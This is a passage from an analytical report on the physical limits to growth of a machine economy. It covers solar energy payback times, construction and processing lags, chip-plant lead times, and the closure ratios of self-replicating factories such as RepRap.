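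The International Energy Agency's solar research programme, IEA PVPS, publishes more detailed figures. For rooftop systems in Europe, Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems*, calculated these payback times:

| Type of panel | Payback time | Energy return over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cadmium telluride | 0.8 years | 38 |
| Monocrystalline silicon | 1.0 years | 30 |
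| Multicrystalline silicon | 1.2 years | 25 |
| Copper indium selenide | 1.2 years | 25 |

The last two types have almost disappeared from the market. For monocrystalline silicon, the factories that make the silicon, wafers, cells and panels use roughly 62 kilowatt-hours per square metre, based on consumption figures from Stucki and colleagues. About three-quarters of that goes into purifying silicon and growing it into crystals. Sawing then turns more than a quarter of the crystal into dust.

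Manufacturers have since cut this waste. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026) compiles new data from assessments of 83 factories. Stucki, who worked on both studies, told pv magazine that wafers and sawing wires have become thinner and that crystal growers recycle more of their scrap (*IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments*, 2026). With the new data, *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) puts the emissions of a European rooftop system at 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 35.8 grams in the 2024 study. If energy use had fallen in proportion, the payback time would be under seven months. The real fall is probably smaller, because the data come from French tenders that favour low-carbon suppliers.

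Fossil power has a lower energy return than solar, but coal power could still expand faster because very little of its energy investment goes into the plant itself. In worked examples in IEA PVPS's *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021), a solar plant delivers 8.5 units of electricity for each unit of energy invested, and a coal plant delivers 3.5. About 95% of the coal plant's investment is the energy for mining and delivering its fuel, which the owners spend year by year as the plant runs.

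Binder's input-output tables show the same pattern. The present American power industry, which mostly burns fuel, takes only about 30 days to generate the electricity used to reproduce it. In a version of the economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's utility-scale solar panels, this takes 1.6 years. The gap is partly because builders now get much of their energy from fuel, which isn't included in the 30 days. But 1.6 years is still a severe limit, because it rules out doubling the power supply in less than 13 months. Binder's solar-powered economy as a whole takes 17 months to double.

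### Electricity or primary energy

Published payback times for the same solar panels can differ by a factor of three depending on how analysts count energy. Most count primary energy, which is energy as it occurs in nature, such as in unburnt coal. A grid that relies on thermal power plants turns only about 30% of its primary energy into electricity. These analysts credit a panel with the primary energy the grid would have used to supply the same electricity, or 3.3 units for each unit the panel delivers.

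The solar plant in the IEA PVPS example took 3,130 megajoules of primary energy per square metre to build and delivers 880 megajoules of electricity per square metre a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a payback time of 3.6 years. Converting the output to primary energy as well shortens the payback time to 13 months and raises the energy return from 8.5 to 28.

In a solar-powered machine economy, the panels' energy payback time depends on whether the factories use electricity or fuel. If they used only electricity, the 3,130 megajoules of primary energy would correspond to about 940 megajoules of electricity, which the panels would take 13 months to supply. If the factories burned only fuel, and replacing each megajoule of fuel took a megajoule of electricity, the panels would need 3.6 years. Real factories use both, and Binder's 1.6 years lies between these extremes.

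Under the primary-energy convention, a change in the grid's efficiency also changes the payback time, even if the panels stay the same, as IEA PVPS points out. This probably explains part of the variation between countries. For rooftop panels made in China, an earlier edition of the Fraunhofer review, as reported by pv Europe, gives payback times ranging from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. India has more sun, but Canada also gets much of its power from dams, which waste little primary energy, so a unit of solar electricity is counted as replacing less primary energy there.

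### The dispute over low solar returns

A few researchers have argued that solar panels in cloudy countries never return the energy invested in them. Ferroni and Hopkirk (2016) concluded in *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems* that panels in Switzerland and countries further north consume more energy than they deliver. Energy Skeptic's *Negative energy return of solar PV in Northern Europe*, a blog post that defends their work, gives the panels' energy return as 0.82, plus or minus 15%. At that level, a solar-powered economy could not replace its panels as they wore out.

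Raugei, Sgouridis and colleagues (2017), a group of 22 researchers, rejected this in a reply with the same main title. They reported calculation errors and inconsistent methods, and judged the Swiss figure to be about ten times too low. They also objected to the calculation's "extended" boundaries, which include more than the energy for making and running the panels. Some studies of this kind convert money into energy. By contrast, Resilience's *EROEI estimates show PV to be a fully mature technology* describes its author's review of older studies, which leaves out wages because they are not an energy input, and finance because including it would count the materials twice.

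The evidence now weighs heavily against the conclusion that Ferroni, Guekos and Hopkirk (2017) defended in *Further considerations*, though neither side has conceded. The review of older studies found average payback times of 3.9 years for monocrystalline and 2.9 years for multicrystalline silicon, both far shorter than a panel's life, using data that lagged about seven years behind industrial practice. The more recent figure for European rooftops is one year. The items outside the usual boundaries would have to raise the energy input of those rooftop systems about 37-fold to bring their return down to 0.82.

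The argument about boundaries still matters for a machine economy. Robots earn no wages, but building them and the factories takes energy. Standard payback times largely leave this energy out because it is small when spread over the decades a factory runs, but it becomes significant in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

### The least energy that materials need

Every material has a thermodynamic minimum, the least energy with which any process could make it from what is available in the ground and the air. Chemists calculate it from a property called Gibbs free energy. Binder compared these minimums with the energy that industry uses now:

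| Material | Energy used today (megajoules per kilogram) | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon for electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

Copper's minimum is below zero because its ore contains sulfur, and turning the sulfur into sulfuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. In practice, most of the energy used to produce copper goes into crushing rock. The table also makes industry look more wasteful than it is, because the figures for today include heat lost in power stations. The best iron and aluminium plants already use less than about twice the minimum, a ratio that has barely improved in decades. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more elaborate equipment, which takes energy to build.

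Better smelting can therefore shorten the payback time only modestly. Using less material can shorten it much more, because a layer can often be ten or a hundred times thinner if it doesn't have to last for decades.

### A solar power system that lasts one year

Binder designed a system on this principle with the help of Claude. He estimates that, at the physical limits, solar, nuclear and fossil power could all have energy payback times of days or weeks. He chose solar because fossil fuels would run out and nuclear plants are large and slow to build. Every part of his system needs to last only one year.

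The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, while the glass alone on a present-day silicon panel weighs about 8 kilograms per square metre. A machine rolls the film out over the ground and staples it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures infrared.

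The film takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make, almost half of it for the plastic sheets. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre, so it pays back its own energy in 28 hours. Moving and storing the power costs far more than capturing it. For a system that supplies power day and night to users 1,000 km away, the payback time breaks down as follows:

| Part of the system | At today's energy cost of materials | At the thermodynamic minimum |
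|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Storage | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Whole system | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The transmission lines are bare aluminium, hung from steel towers and held at plus and minus 500,000 volts relative to ground. The payback time would rise from 4.3 days if people used the power on the spot to 28 days if they used it 3,000 km away.

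For storage, Binder uses iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion. But the ore costs almost nothing, and lithium-ion batteries would take about ten times as much material. Batteries also reduce the aluminium needed for power lines, because a line without them has to carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

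A payback time of 10.4 days is 55 times shorter than the 1.6 years for present solar power. If anything, Binder's method overstates the payback time, because he counts much of the input as primary energy but the output as electricity.

### Adding the factories' own energy

The 10.4 days include the energy that passes through the smelters, wire mills and chip plants, but not the energy that went into building them. To include it, Binder calculates a breakeven time for each plant, which is how long the plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it. For the aluminium cell described earlier, this is 16 days.

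In an economy growing at a rate g, the average age of equipment is only 1/g. At 5% a day, the average smelter has been running for just 20 days, and its output so far has to bear the whole energy cost of building it. If a production step contributes t days to the payback time and its plant has a breakeven time of b days, the plant adds another t × b × g days. Adding up all 36 steps gives

T = T₀ + Cg,

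where T₀ is the payback time if factories cost nothing (10.4 days) and C is the sum of t × b over all the steps (154, in units of days squared). Faster growth now makes the payback time longer, because the factories are younger. Since g can't exceed 1/T, the fastest possible growth satisfies

Cg² + T₀g = 1,

and the solution of this quadratic equation is

g = (√(T₀² + 4C) − T₀) / 2C.

With Binder's numbers, g is 0.054 per day and the doubling time is 13 days. The factories add 8.3 days to the payback time, bringing it to 18.7 days. Aluminium smelting accounts for 46 of the 154 units in C, and making transmission towers accounts for 29. The plant that makes silicon power devices uses about 1% of the direct energy, but it accounts for 17 units because its breakeven time is 151 days.

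Delays lengthen the doubling time further. Materials spend days in processing, and Binder estimates that most of the plants would take two to three weeks to build, with the hottest furnaces taking up to five. The last column of this table includes those delays:

| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, daytime only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
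| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The delays in the table assume that all the plants are side by side. Binder also added delays of up to 12 days for transport and waiting at every link in the chain, and the doubling times stayed between about ten days and a month.

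The factory figures are less certain than the panel figures. Binder had Claude design the lightest plant that could perform each step for a year and estimate how long it would take to build. Relative to the energy passing through them, most of these plants embody between a sixth as much energy as their present-day counterparts and about the same amount. Delivery vehicles are the exception, at a nineteenth, mainly because they would run around the clock. As a check, Binder repeated the calculation with the capital that American industry uses today, and the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32. The estimate of weeks therefore depends much more on the thin, short-lived equipment in the field than on Claude's lightweight factories.

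### Durability, rare elements and the rest of industry

No one has shown that this equipment would last a year. The battery needs a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, and a year has 8,760. Passing the standard tests wouldn't show whether the film would survive, either. TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS Report On Mitigating Solar PV Degradation For Long-Term Efficiency*, which covers perovskite and other new panels, notes that these tests don't examine the stability of polymers, and Binder's panel is mostly polymer.

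Combining the quadratic with the service-life equation shows that if everything in the field failed after two months, the growth rate would fall by only about 3%. If it failed after four weeks, the doubling time before delays would rise from 13 days to 17. Durability would matter more once growth slowed. An economy of constant size whose equipment lasted two months would have to use at least a sixth of its energy to replace it.

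Manufacturing the film is also unproven. Philipps and Warmuth list a record laboratory efficiency of 26.9% for perovskite cells, while Binder assumes about 25% for two-layer film made by the square kilometre. His energy figure for the moisture barrier assumes faster coating methods than makers of flexible electronics use today. If the film were half as efficient, the system would need twice as much of it, but this would add only about two days to the payback time, plus a little for extra cable. But if factories couldn't coat the film quickly, or if moisture got through, the design would need a different panel.

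Some of the elements are scarce. By Binder's figures, known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out once the system supplied 60 to 70 terawatts, a little under two doublings beyond his smallest case of 18 terawatts. At 16 days per doubling, that growth would take about a month. Seawater contains far more iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks that perovskites without caesium should be possible. Tin would run short next, at several hundred terawatts, and copper at about 1,000. These shortages would limit how long growth could continue with the same materials, but they would hardly affect the first doubling if mines could raise their output fast enough.

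The batteries are sized for nights, not for cloudy weeks or winters, so a real system would need extra panels, more storage or users who could shut down when power was short.

The largest uncertainty lies outside the power system. The 16-day doubling time is calculated as if all the energy went into building more of the power system, and it means only that energy need not prevent such fast growth. Even if energy were free, the rest of industry, using present methods, would keep the economy from doubling faster than about every five and a half months. Binder expects that mining and smelting could speed up enough, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which are harder to analyse from physical principles. If those industries kept the doubling time at five and a half months, his solar power system would need only about 5% of its own output to grow at the same rate.

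## Process durations and construction delays

Processing and construction delays lengthen the doubling time of Binder's solar power system from 13 days to 16. The waits are longer in most of industry. A concrete slab, for example, needs about a month to reach full strength. Pouring a thousand slabs at once raises throughput, the amount finished per month, but the process still takes a month. Payback times measure only throughput, so waits like this must be added to them.

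### How a lag slows growth

A lag is the delay between committing an input and the moment the resulting capital starts to produce. Let a be the yearly output per unit of capital, and suppose that the owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out. With a lag of L years, the capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, when the stock was smaller:

dK/dt = a × K(t − L).

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, then K(t − L) is K(t) × e^(−gL). Dividing both sides by K(t) gives

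g = a × e^(−gL).

Since g appears on both sides, the quickest way to solve this is by trial. With a lag of half a year and a equal to 1, a guess of 0.70 makes the right side e^(−0.35), which is also about 0.70. Other values of a give:

| Output per unit of capital (a) | Doubling time without a lag | Growth rate with a half-year lag | Doubling time with a half-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 0.41 | 20 months |
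| 1 | 8.3 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.65 | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 5.7 | 44 days |

In the last two rows, the economy doubles in less time than it takes to finish a single machine. This is possible because many batches are under way at once, each larger than the one before. The delay still slows growth, because new capital was started when the economy was smaller. In the third row, the stock grows 3.8-fold during the half-year wait, so the capital being finished now was started by an economy about a quarter of the present size.

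When the lag is much shorter than the doubling time, the growth rate g is close to a, so it rises almost in proportion to machine productivity. When the lag is long, g rises only with the logarithm of a, so making machines ten times as productive (from 10 to 100) only about doubles the growth rate. Once the lag exceeds 1.44 times the doubling time, halving the lag raises the growth rate more than doubling the output of every machine does.

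Binder's solar designs include examples near both ends. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the version that supplies power on the spot in daytime has a payback time of 1.7 days and an average processing lag of 1.8 days. The lag cuts its maximum growth rate almost in half. The version that sends daytime power 1,000 km has a payback time of 12.3 days and a lag of 2.1 days, and loses only about an eighth. (Neither figure counts the factories.)

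### Which waits matter most

In a long supply chain, each input waits a different length of time. If w₁ is the share of resources that waits L₁ years, and so on, the equation becomes

g = a × (w₁e^(−gL₁) + w₂e^(−gL₂) + …).

When the lags are short, this is nearly the same as using one average lag, with each wait weighted by the resources tied up in it. The slowest step in the solar system's supply chain is refining copper or nickel, which takes about a week. But those metals account for only 4% of the system's energy, so they add only about a quarter of a day to the average.

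A slow step also delays growth more when it comes late in the chain, because it holds up all the resources already spent. If a factory takes six months to build and spending is spread evenly, inputs are tied up for an average of three months, half the construction time. Two months of commissioning would then hold up all of those inputs, raising the average to five months. A month of commissioning therefore slows growth as much as two months of construction.

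Transport delays add up in a similar way. Binder's solar materials pass through two or three transport stages, so a ten-day delay at each stage causes a total lag of 20 to 30 days.

### Physical limits, habits and queues

Most of the durations below come from Binder's models. The figures for full-strength concrete and lithography machines come from *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

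| Process | Duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium electrolysis | 1 day | Metal passing through the molten bath |
| Copper or nickel electrorefining | 7 days | A low current, so that the metal doesn't grow spikes |
| Heating a new furnace lining | 1–2 weeks | Fast heating would crack it |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | Cement reacting with water |
| Concrete reaching full strength | About 1 month | The same reaction |
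| Growing cells for medicines | 30–60 days | Cell growth |
| Advanced chips, from bare wafer to finished wafer | About 90 days | A long sequence of steps, and waiting between them |
| Building a power transformer | 3 months | Fabrication |
| Assembling an EUV lithography machine | 4–5 months | Precision assembly |
| Assembling an airframe | 9–12 months | Assembly |
| Building a ship's hull | 12 months | Assembly |

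Chemistry or heat limits the speed of the processes in the first six rows, so more workers would not shorten them. But these limits apply to particular methods. For example, builders can cast concrete parts elsewhere while they prepare the ground, or use a steel frame instead. Much of the time taken by other processes is due to customary practice. Aluminium spends about a day in the smelting cell, but Binder puts the usual production cycle at a week. The other six days presumably go to casting, handling and waiting for the next step.

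Order backlogs can make a buyer wait years for a transformer that takes three months to make. More transformer factories would shorten that wait, so Binder counts only the three months. The Samsung engineer gives the lead time for an EUV machine as 12 to 18 months, about three times the assembly time. Part of the difference is time in the queue, and part is the time it takes to make the optics and other components before assembly can start.

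### How fast factories go up

Binder cites Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which he says took 168 days, as an example of the best current practice. Those were working days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, and PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) adds that they ran from permitting to the final electrical work. At five working days a week, 168 days is nearly eight months. Car production started later still. Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles* says that the plant broke ground in January 2019 and began production by the end of the year.

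Tesla's newer battery plant across the road shows more clearly how long commissioning takes. Builders broke ground on 23 May 2024, and trial production began 218 days later, on 27 December (CarNewsChina, *Satellite images illustrate how Tesla completed Shanghai Megafactory in 7 months*, 2025). Official production started 46 days after that, on 11 February 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production*, 2025). The plant was easier to build than many others would be because it buys its battery cells from other companies.

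Data centres can go up faster. Colossus, an AI supercomputer that draws about 300 megawatts, took 122 days to build, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual time at one to two years. Sites of more than a gigawatt typically take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion is likely to take four or five. Large sites consist of several buildings, and the first can start operating while the others are still being built, which shortens the average wait. Advanced chip plants take two to four years, according to the Samsung engineer.

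Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months. The Shanghai plants make six months look plausible for assembly plants. No comparable example supports building a factory in three months, or building chip plants and refineries in three to six months.

### What delays do in Binder's models

*The AI Industrial Explosion* tests a range of average lags for structures and equipment. The growth rates below assume emergency use of plants and do not allow for depletion of resources:

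| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 months | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Structures and equipment have roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing economy, so L can be set to the plain average of the two lags. With that value and a = 0.79, the one-line lag equation reproduces every figure in the table to within 0.03. The result therefore depends very little on the details of the 398 industries.

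Even in the bottom right corner of the table, where the economy doubles in 18 months, it grows more than half as fast as it would without delays. An average wait of two years means that structures take about four years to build. The six-month structure lag in Binder's headline estimate corresponds to a construction time of about a year, which is cautious compared with his own forecast of three to six months. Replacing his 168 days with eight months would barely change anything. The table also slightly overstates the effect of delays, because the capital figures already include some interest paid during construction. At 5% a year, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the measured cost.

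Binder's second calculation gives each industry its own delays. He assumed that AI management would eliminate time spent on permits and administration and match the fastest construction times on record. He divided commissioning times by about three in 19 industries, including metals, chemicals, chip plants and electric power. He also cut production cycles, mostly one to three weeks today, to a third of their length, and divided shipping times by 1.3 to 3. He assumed farming and forestry would become only 20% faster, and left the curing time of concrete products and the growing time of cell cultures unchanged.

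The construction times are the best supported of these, since someone has achieved them at least once. The threefold cuts are assumptions. They also matter more in the second calculation than delays did in the first, because a lag reduces fast growth more than slow growth. The second calculation reaches growth rates of 1 to 2 per year, at which an average wait of one year would multiply the output needed for new capital by roughly three to seven.

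### Whether one slow process can set a floor

If a part takes L years to be ready and the economy doubles every D years, the economy grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. The resources that went into the part would have grown by the same factor if they had been invested in the rest of the economy.

| Average wait | Economy doubles every year | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
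| 30 days | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 90 days | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 2 years | 4 | 64 | 17 million |

A slow part becomes a much greater burden as growth speeds up. An economy that doubles every year can easily use a part that takes two years to make, provided the part is a small share of what it builds. It starts four times as many as it currently needs, and by the time they are ready, it needs them all. The same economy could not double every month unless it found a way to do without the part.

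The simplest way to avoid a slow process is often to use a substitute for its product. Binder treats forestry as a 90-day process, the time needed to harvest and mill trees that are already standing. When he used a one-year growing cycle instead, the growth rates he had calculated from older production methods changed by 0.15 to 0.45 per year, a large effect for a material a machine economy hardly needs. Real trees take much longer than a year to grow, but builders would switch to steel or plastic long before timber limited the growth of the whole economy. Binder's model can't make that switch on its own, because it chooses among complete sets of historical methods.

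Stockpiles help for a while. Ten years' supply of a part at today's rate of use would last only three years in an economy that doubled every year, and each further doubling would need a new stockpile as large as everything used before it. Three years might still be enough time to build the factories that are slow to build.

Starting more of the slow parts makes up for their long build times only once growth is under way. If a chip plant takes two years to build and nobody has started one, no new plant will open for two years, however many the economy orders. Long build times can therefore set a minimum time for the first doubling or two.

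### Chips as the difficult case

An economy run by AI needs chips, and making them involves several long waits. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that chip production probably has the longest time lag of the feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement.

Wafers take months to process. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that production on its 3-nanometre process would start in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because of the time wafers take to process (AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*). The process has well over a thousand steps. SemiAnalysis estimated that each wafer needs 30 to 35 exposures in EUV machines, so a plant with ten of these machines could make only about 15,000 wafers a month. Ten more machines would double the output, but each wafer would still have to go through the same steps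 in order.

However, wafers spend most of those months waiting for a machine, because chip plants keep their expensive machines busy. EmbeddedRelated describes the time in the plant as "longer than it could be, but about as long as it should be". In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a job takes 1/(1 − u) times its processing time, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 90% busy, nine days of processing take 90 days. At 50%, they take 18 days, but the plant needs 80% more machines for the same output. If machines were the only cost, running them at 50% would pay off only in an economy that doubled in less than about 12 weeks.

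Binder assumes that AI management would cut the 90 days to 30. In this model, which is simpler than a real plant, that would take almost 30% more machines, which he does not appear to count. He also assumes that plants in general would run closer to full capacity than they do now, which tends to make queues longer.

New plants are a bigger obstacle than wafers. An advanced plant has historically taken two to four years to build and another one to two years to reach a good yield (the share of chips that work). The Samsung engineer argues that AI could not skip this second stage. A change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350, some faults appear only at full production volume, and nobody can simulate the whole process. Engineers have to run wafers, look at the failures and try again, and each run can take months.

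Suppose a chip plant takes two years to build, so that the capital put into it waits one year on average, and that raising the yield takes another year. The average wait is then two years, which would quadruple the plant's effective cost in an economy that doubles every year. Electronics make up 6.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so quadrupling the cost of all electronics plants would add roughly a fifth to the capital the economy needs. Chip plants use more capital than other electronics plants, but they are only part of the sector. If the economy doubled every four months, the cost would rise 64-fold, and electronics plants would take several times as much capital as everything else combined.

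djbinder is right that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times at the pace in his first calculation, about one doubling a year, but doubling every four months would also require much shorter lead times. If builders could finish a chip plant in six months and bring it up to full yield in three more, the average wait would be six months and the extra capital only about 12%.

Chip yield might well rise faster than it has in the past. The figure of one to two years is for companies introducing a new generation of chips. A machine economy that copied existing plants would start with a process that already worked, though it would still have to tune each plant.

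The Samsung engineer is much more pessimistic. If AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, the engineer expects output of advanced chips to grow by 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14%, even with capable humanoid robots. Output would then double in just over four years instead of a little over five. The engineer calls the figure "ultimately a guess", and it covers only the next two or three years, hardly longer than it takes to build one plant. It is reasonable evidence that chips would hold back early growth, but weak evidence about the later pace, when thousands of robot-built plants could be under construction at once.

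Older kinds of chips, which are made without EUV machines, would relieve some of the pressure. EmbeddedRelated attributes the shortage of factories for these chips mostly to money, since chipmakers won't pay for new factories without a guarantee of long-term demand. A machine economy would provide that demand, and its motors, vehicles and power converters could probably use these chips. Switching would be harder for its data centres, because they would need more chips and more electricity for the same amount of computing.

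## Closure and the parts that must be imported

An economy that can build chip plants can make up for their long lead times by starting enough of them early. A smaller self-replicating system might not be able to build one at all, and then it can grow only as fast as someone else supplies it with chips. Engineers measure this dependence with the closure ratio, the share of a system's own parts, usually by mass, that the system can make itself:

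closure ratio = mass of the parts it makes / mass of all the parts in one copy.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the rest "vitamin parts", because people have to eat vitamin C while most other vertebrates make their own.

Full closure is possible, at least with human workers, since all the world's factories were built using the products of other factories. Nobody knows how small a fully closed set of machines could be. The book's example of a single site that came close is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars. But a factory that makes every part of a car can't necessarily make the furnaces and presses it would need to copy itself.

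### Mass, part types, energy and control

| Closure by | Share of |
|---|---|
| Mass | The tonnes in one copy that the system makes itself |
| Part type | The different designs in one copy that it can make |
| Energy | The energy used in running and copying itself that it generates |
| Information or control | The instructions and decisions that come from its own computers |

These ratios can differ greatly for the same system. Suppose a 100-tonne system has 1,000 types of part and makes 300 of them, including beams, housings, pipes and gears, which together weigh 99 tonnes. It imports the other 700, such as chips, sensors and small bearings, which together weigh one tonne. The system is 99% closed by mass but only 30% closed by part type. If its own parts are worth $5 a kilogram and the imported ones $1,000, the imports make up two-thirds of its value. Mass is the natural measure for a lunar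 factory, because launch companies charge by the kilogram, but on Earth the price of the imports matters more.

Control is the hardest of the four to quantify. Feynman's metal shed imports nearly all of its control, because the AI that runs it is in a distant data centre. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that makes almost all its own parts but relies on human operators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* would still count this factory as self-replicating. That is a reasonable definition, but the factory can't keep doubling unless the number of operators doubles too.

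None of these ratios accounts for production time. A system with one small lathe may be able to make every gear it needs, but if the gears for one copy take three years to make, the system won't double in one year. The book credits a 1980 NASA study with separating the questions of whether a system can make all its parts, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough.

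### Growth on a fixed supply of imports

A 100-tonne system that is 96% closed by mass needs four tonnes of imports per copy, 25 times less than shipping the whole thing. If suppliers deliver 100 tonnes a year, they support 25 new copies a year, however many systems are already at work. Suppose that each system could otherwise copy itself once a year:

| Systems at work | Imports needed to double in a year | Time to double on 100 tonnes a year |
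|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 tonnes | 1 year |
| 25 | 100 tonnes | 1 year |
| 100 | 400 tonnes | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 4,000 tonnes | 40 years |

Starting from one system, growth stops being exponential after less than five years. From then on it is linear, at 25 copies a year. In general, if N systems of mass M have closure ratio c and grow at a rate g, they need

imports per year = (1 − c) × M × g × N.

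Since N grows at rate g, imports have to grow at that rate too. Better closure only delays the point at which imports limit growth. Raising c from 96% to 99% lets the same 100 tonnes of imports support 100 copies a year instead of 25, which allows two more doublings. Each further tenfold cut in the imported share adds another 3.3 doublings.

Wear slows growth further. If a tenth of the imported parts fail each year, 250 systems need all 100 tonnes of imports for replacements, and growth stops.

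*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that starts with equipment from Earth. In the model, nearly full closure is far easier to reach than full closure, but the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially as long as some parts must be imported. Even if the industry imported only computer chips, launching them would become too expensive within a few decades.

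A machine economy on Earth would be much better placed, because it could start as a small customer of a large industry. If it began by using a thousandth of the world's chips, it could double almost ten times before it needed all of them, even if chipmakers never expanded. After that, its growth would depend on how fast the chip industry could grow, so it would have to include chip plants.

### What the RepRap printer made and what its builders bought

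RepRap is an open-source 3D printer designed to print parts for more RepRaps. In 2008 its first production model, Darwin, printed the plastic parts for a second machine, which a project member put together by hand. The copy worked and printed one of its own parts, a belt tensioner.

*Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) counts the parts of Darwin, a RepRap printer whose mechanics Sells designed. Printed parts made up 13% of the total, and nuts, bolts and washers made up 73%. Excluding these fasteners raises the printed share to 48%, the figure the RepRap project usually gives. Sells preferred a part count to mass or volume because each part is a distinct element of the design. But he counted a complete circuit board or motor as one part, and counting every resistor would have lowered the printed share.

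He excluded the fasteners because glue could replace most of them in a finished product. Excluding them almost quadruples the share, but the printer doesn't make any more of its own parts, and someone still has to buy the glue. The count also omits the plastic filament, the electricity, the computer and the callipers used to adjust the machine.

Printed parts made up only about a tenth of Darwin's mass. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) gives their volume as 1,200 millilitres, in plastics a little denser than water, and the whole machine weighed 14 kg. Its successor, Mendel, had slightly less printed plastic but weighed only 7 kg, so printed parts were between a sixth and a fifth of its mass, though still 48% of its parts by count.

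Sells expected that, if developers concentrated on self-manufacture, a redesign would reach 67% in about a year, and new print heads for resin, metal alloy and flexible plastic would raise that to 94% after about two more. Motors, electronic components, cables, a solenoid and the heating wire would still have been imported. Nearly two years after the forecast, the highest figure Jones and colleagues reported was 57%, for machines whose owners had replaced the rolling bearings with plain ones. Mendel was cheaper, lighter and easier to carry than Darwin, and its users probably cared more about that than about self-manufacture.

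RepRap also provides a rare measurement of replication speed. Darwin took about 100 hours to print its parts, and assembly took about 20, so a copy took five days of continuous work. Jones and colleagues estimate that the number of RepRaps and printers derived from them rose from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later. That is a doubling every three months, 18 times as long as the work to make a copy. Many of the 4,500 were not printed copies, because companies were selling versions with laser-cut parts. The doubling time mostly reflects how quickly people decided to build a printer and ordered the motors.

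### Making the last parts or designing them out

Lists of vitamin parts are much alike across different machines. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), for example, describes a spacecraft that would make its mechanical components but bring its computers, sensors, solar cells, lasers and even power cables from Earth.

Chips are usually the first choice for import, because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the ratio of machine to product at roughly 35,000 to 1 by weight. A 100-tonne seed, the initial set of machines from which an industry grows, is too small to include a chip plant, but an industry of a million such systems could easily include several. It therefore makes sense to import chips at first and build the plant later. Metzger and colleagues propose this for lunar industry, with successive generations of machinery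 making 90%, 95%, 99% and finally all of their electronics locally.

Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, and some of those will be missing too. If 100 missing types call for machines with 50 new types, and those 50 call for another 25, the list ends at 200. If every 100 new types brought in another 100, it would never end. Designers can shorten the list by doing without a part, usually at some cost in performance:

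| Part | Why it is hard to make | How to avoid it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling bearings | Hard steel, ground very accurately | Plain bearings | More friction and wear |
| Motors | Fine windings, magnets and a magnetic core | One motor driving several movements | Slower or heavier machines |
| Advanced chips | Huge plants and very pure materials | Older, coarser chips | More power for the same computing |
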